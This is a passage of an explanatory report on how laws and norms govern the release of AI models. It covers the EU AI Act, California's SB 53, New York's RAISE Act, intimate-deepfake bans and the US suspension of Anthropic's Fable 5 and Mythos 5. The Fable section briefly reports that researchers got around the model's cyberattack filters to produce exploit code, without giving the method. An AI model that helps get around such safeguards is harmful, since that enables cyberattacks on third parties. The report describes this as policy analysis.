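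Outsiders can detect some failures to follow the commitments. Epoch AI could count the papers that reported no evaluation, and a journal could ask for an evaluation before publishing, though the commitments don't propose this. They do suggest that journals make DNA screening a condition of publication, which an editor could enforce by asking for a receipt.

No one is responsible for judging whether signatories keep their commitments. The drafters could have appointed a panel, as the NeurIPS organisers did for ethics, but scientists who had signed voluntarily might have resented it. Funders can check the commitment on buying DNA by asking grantees which suppliers they use, and can withhold grants from those who break it. No one has similar power over the commitment on releasing models, so the only sanction there is disapproval by colleagues.

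The commitments reach some developers of biology models better than others. Universities produce most publicly documented biology models, so a norm among professors is aimed at the right people, and the signatories include some of the best-known names in the field. But the United States and China together account for the majority of those models, and only six signatories work in China. DNA screening reaches many more people than the signatories, because someone who downloads a protein model without having signed the commitments will probably still have to order DNA from a company that can refuse the order.

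## Laws that govern model release

Unlike the protein designers' commitments, laws also bind people who never agreed to them. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois (SB 315) have passed laws that set conditions for releasing some AI models. Legislators wrote these laws mainly to regulate large developers, so they don't cover many of the people in the earlier cases.

### What the EU requires

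Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has imposed duties on providers anywhere in the world that put *general-purpose AI models* on the European market. These are models that can competently do a wide range of tasks. Regulators identify them mainly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. The European Commission's *General FAQ* sets the guideline at more than 10^23 operations for models that generate language, images or video. A model below that threshold can still qualify if it is general enough.

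A provider has five basic duties:

- keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models
- give information to companies that build products on the model
- adopt a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the training data
- appoint a representative in the EU, if the provider is based elsewhere

Someone who releases a model under a genuinely open licence, and publishes its weights and architecture, does not have to prepare the documentation, provide the information for other companies or appoint a representative. They still need a copyright policy and a data summary.

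The open-source exemption does not cover models with *systemic risk*, which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will. It must also test the model against deliberate attacks, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The last duty makes little sense for open weights, which anyone can download. A provider can argue that a model above the threshold does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

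A developer that meets these duties may still publish the weights. Under Article 93 the Commission can tell a provider to withdraw or recall a model, but a recall would not remove copies people had already saved.

Article 101 of the EU AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could impose these fines only from 2 August 2026. In the year before that, the AI Office offered to work with companies that had signed its code of practice rather than treat incomplete compliance as a breach. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

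### California and New York

| Law | Who it covers | Main duties | Enforcer and maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a report when deploying a new model, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days | The attorney general, $1 million per violation |
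| New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Publish safety protocols, and report safety incidents within 72 hours | The attorney general, $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |

In California, the larger developers must also publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law's definition of deployment includes letting other people copy or modify a model, so it covers open weights. The law does not set a level of danger above which a developer must withhold a model. The maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, or 0.2% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, which is unlikely to decide whether that company releases a model.

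### GPT-4chan under the 2026 rules

None of these laws existed when Yannic Kilcher released GPT-4chan in June 2022. Suppose he did the same thing in December 2026. His base model, GPT-J, has about 6 billion parameters and saw about 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in training. A standard estimate allows six operations for each parameter and token:

6 × (6 × 10^9) × (4 × 10^11) ≈ 1.4 × 10^22 operations.

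| Threshold | Operations | Multiple of GPT-J's training compute |
|---|---|---|
| EU guideline for a general-purpose model | 10^23 | 7 |
| EU presumption of systemic risk | 10^25 | 700 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | 7,000 |

GPT-J falls below all three thresholds. The Commission describes 10^23 FLOP as typical for a model with a billion parameters trained on a large dataset. GPT-J has six times as many parameters but was trained on much less text than newer models, and would have needed about 2.8 trillion tokens to reach 10^23 FLOP.

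Kilcher also didn't train GPT-J himself. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who fine-tunes a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the original compute. For GPT-J, that would be about 133 billion tokens. The archive he used has 134.5 million posts, which would have to average almost 1,000 tokens for one pass to reach that limit, and 4chan posts are far shorter. Kilcher could therefore upload the weights in December 2026 without having to file any paperwork with the AI Office or California's attorney general, unless the Commission decided that his model was unusually general for its size.

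Kilcher's bots, however, could fall under Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since August 2026. It requires providers to design systems that talk to people so that those people know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. It wasn't obvious to the users of /pol/. The Act's exemptions would probably not help Kilcher. According to AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), a copy of the law in a database of AI legislation, the open-source exemption does not cover systems that fall under Article 50, and the exemption for research before a product launch does not cover tests in real-world conditions. It is less clear whether the Act covers someone who posts from outside the EU on an American forum. The Act applies to a foreign provider if people use the system's output in the EU, so a regulator would have to argue that Europeans reading the posts counted as use.

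California's older law on bots probably wouldn't apply to Kilcher. It forbids using an undisclosed bot to deceive people in order to sell them something or influence their vote, and he was doing neither.

Laws on illegal content are less predictable. JURIST's commentary argued that he had broken European data protection law by training on people's posts without their consent. Lack of consent isn't enough to show that, because consent is only one of several legal grounds for using personal data, and the posts were anonymous. The commentary also raised hate speech laws. American law protects most hateful speech, while many European countries punish public incitement to racial hatred, so whether he broke these laws would depend on the content of particular posts and where prosecutors brought the case.

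The law of 2026 thus divides the case roughly as Percy Liang and Rob Reich did in their statement, where they condemned the bots but did not address the weights. Frontier laws and community norms also cover different people. Kilcher could have trained a model a hundred times larger and still stayed below the two higher thresholds. The developers above those thresholds are mostly companies that no researchers' petition has ever censured by name.

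### Does publishing a model forfeit the research exemption?

The AI Act exempts scientific research, so academics might expect to be safe. Wernick and Meding (2026), in *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms*, argue that a researcher can lose the exemption by publishing a model. They reason as follows:

1. Article 2(6) exempts models and systems that someone developed and "put into service" solely for scientific research.
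2. Putting a system into service means using it yourself or supplying it directly to a user for first use. Placing it on the market is a separate act, which the exemption doesn't mention.
3. Article 2(8) exempts research and testing in general, but only until the model reaches the market or goes into service.
4. Uploading a model to Hugging Face places it on the market, even if downloads are free. The upload therefore takes the model outside both exemptions.

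Conferences encourage authors to publish their models, but Wernick and Meding point out that ICML's research ethics rules require compliance with the AI Act. A researcher who follows the field's norm of openness could therefore break both the law and ICML's rules.

The first three steps are reasonable readings of the text. Once anybody can download a model for any purpose, it is hard to maintain that research is its sole purpose, even if one reads Article 2(6) as exempting a *model* built for research, whatever its maker later does with it. Recital 25, part of the EU AI Act's introductory explanation, supports both readings. It commits the Act to respecting freedom of science, but it protects research on models only "prior to being placed on the market".

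The fourth step is the weak one, because the Act defines making a model available on the market as supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. Wernick and Meding acknowledge this difficulty. Under EU guidance on product law, whether an activity is commercial is decided case by case, based on how regularly someone supplies a product and what they intend. The guidance excludes occasional supplies by charities and hobbyists. A doctoral student who uploads one model with her thesis looks much more like a hobbyist than a manufacturer.

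They answer that "commercial" must have a broad meaning here, because the Act is meant to cover public bodies and otherwise wouldn't. But the Act already covers most public bodies through its definition of "putting into service", which doesn't mention commerce. A benefits office that runs its own system for scoring claimants, for example, has put it into service. The argument for a broad meaning is stronger for general-purpose models, because under the Act only a *system* can be put into service. If "commercial" has a narrow meaning, a state laboratory could give away a very large model without having any obligations to the Commission.

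Losing the exemption also has a limited effect. It matters only if the Act regulates that kind of model. For an openly licensed general-purpose model below 10^25 operations, the researcher would need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. The heavier duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring or policing, apply to complete systems rather than to weights alone, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed them until December 2027 at the earliest.

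A university researcher publishing weights in December 2026 therefore faces little risk from regulators. Wernick and Meding think research organisations are an unlikely priority for enforcement. They worry more that university lawyers will advise against publishing whenever the law is unclear, which is plausible. Their argument is stronger for researchers at companies, whose uploads are easier to call commercial, and for universities that work with companies.

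Labelling a model "for research only" might help show what its developer intended. But Wernick and Meding warn that a general-purpose model with that restriction would no longer count as open source, so its developer would lose the lighter duties for open-source models. They ask for a revision of the Act or an authoritative interpretation. The July amendments did not change either research exemption. The Commission can issue guidelines, but only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the text means.

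### Bans on intimate deepfakes

The July regulation added two prohibitions, which apply from 2 December 2026. One covers AI systems that make realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and the other covers systems that make child sexual abuse material. Neither has a compute threshold, so they can apply to small developers that the other rules don't cover. Wernick and Meding put the maximum fine for prohibited systems at €35 million.

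A provider breaks the ban by offering a system intended for such images. A provider also breaks it by offering a general image generator without reasonable safeguards, if people can foreseeably and repeatedly use it to make such images. Possible safeguards include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse and filtering its output. They must withstand foreseeable attempts to get around them "without significant technical modification". The developer of an open-weight model would probably not be responsible if someone else retrained it to remove the safeguards, but that person would become a provider by offering the altered system to others.

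The ban covers systems, and Wernick and Meding explain that a model becomes a system when someone combines it with other components, such as a user interface. The ban would clearly cover the nude-making apps that AI Forensics found on Hugging Face if Europeans can use them, but it might not cover a LoRA of a celebrity uploaded as a bare file. The regulation's introduction mentions open-source releases when discussing which corrections to expect of a provider, so legislators evidently meant to cover some of them, but a court may have to decide whether an add-on file is a system.

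Someone who makes such images privately at home is probably not a "deployer" under the AI Act, because the definition excludes personal, non-professional use. Criminal law may still apply. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate deepfakes without the consent of the people depicted, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The act does not regulate the models that generate them.

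### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The EU and the states set their rules in advance, but in June 2026 the US government halted two models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without any such rule. Anthropic had launched both on 9 June. They share the same underlying model, but Fable was for the general public and had filters to block help with cyberattacks, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of security partners.

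At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The order applied inside the United States as well as abroad, and to Anthropic's foreign employees. Gizmodo reported that the company had less than ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut off access for all of them.

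Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's filters and used it to identify software flaws and, in one case, to produce code that showed how to exploit one. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the former White House AI adviser David Sacks said that the method could produce a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), however, called the software flaws minor and already known.

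Anthropic later tested older and weaker models, including one from a rival and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, and reported that all of them could write the same exploit. If so, Fable added almost no risk in this case, though Anthropic was not a neutral tester.

On 26 June the government allowed Mythos back for a select group, which included over 100 American companies and federal agencies according to Bove (2026), *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable returned the next day. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a new filter blocks the Amazon method in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless requests more often. Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to its most advanced models for testing before a broad release.

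### Was the order lawful?

The letter was an "is informed" notice, which lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it now needs an export licence. Just Security notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls this letter the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

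Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the legal basis for the order doubtful. Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, but the order covered all foreigners and identified no military use. A more basic problem is that export law controls the transfer of technology, and someone who sends Fable a question receives only an answer, not the weights or the code. Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Rozenshtein adds that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that members doubted existing law covered it.

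The government could argue that people can use a model's answers to train a copy, and that some answers might themselves count as controlled technology if they helped someone build a cyber weapon. But the letter restricted the models as a whole and didn't list any dangerous answers. A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before the government lifted it.

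Critics also objected to the procedure. S&P Global (2026) reported that the head of the responsible Commerce bureau told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the order and that no such review was required. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. Rozenshtein likewise called on Congress to write proper standards.

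Some suspected that a grudge against Anthropic motivated the order, since the Pentagon had blacklisted the company earlier that year and the defense secretary publicly celebrated the order. The government's treatment of OpenAI suggests otherwise. Nolan reports that OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 after officials found similar capabilities in it. Even if the government treated both companies equally, that would not make the standard clearer to the next developer.

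The R Street Institute, a think tank, argued that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. Here there was one, because both models ran on servers that Anthropic and its cloud partners controlled. The objection is much stronger for open weights. Export rules also exempt software that is already widely available, which Anthropic could plausibly have claimed for Fable, according to Harvard Law Review. A developer who had put the weights online would have a stronger claim. The government could stop Fable in an evening because Anthropic had not released the weights, and a less cautious developer would have been harder to stop, both technically and legally.

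### The five tests

| Test | EU duties for general-purpose models | California's SB 53 | EU deepfake bans | The Fable 5 order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated rule | Published duties and compute thresholds | Published duties and a compute threshold | Clear for purpose-built systems, less so for "reasonable" safeguards | None before the letter arrived |
| Detection | Providers notify the Commission, which can demand documents | Published reports, incident reports and protected whistleblowers | Apps are visible, but uploaders can disguise files | Amazon's researchers |
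| Judge | The Commission, and ultimately the Court of Justice | The attorney general and the courts | Regulators and courts | The Commerce Department |
| Sanction | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to €35 million | Loss of the product |
| Reach | Providers on the EU market, mostly above 10^23 operations | Developers above 10^26 operations | Anyone offering such a system in the EU | One company |

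Legislatures have decided who judges whether a developer has broken the rules, which researchers never managed to do for their own norms. They have been less clear about which models can be released. The EU and California both require developers to assess or describe the risks of their largest models, but neither specifies a test result that would oblige them to keep the weights private. The deepfake bans come closest to such a rule, because a developer can know in advance that offering a system built to undress people in images is illegal.

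Compute thresholds make it easier for a company to know whether it has legal duties, and they spare small developers paperwork they couldn't afford. But compute is a weak indicator of what a small model can do. Someone who fine-tunes a six-billion-parameter model to write racist abuse and uploads it under a pseudonym has no report to file with the EU or California. If anyone refuses the upload, it will probably be the hosting site.
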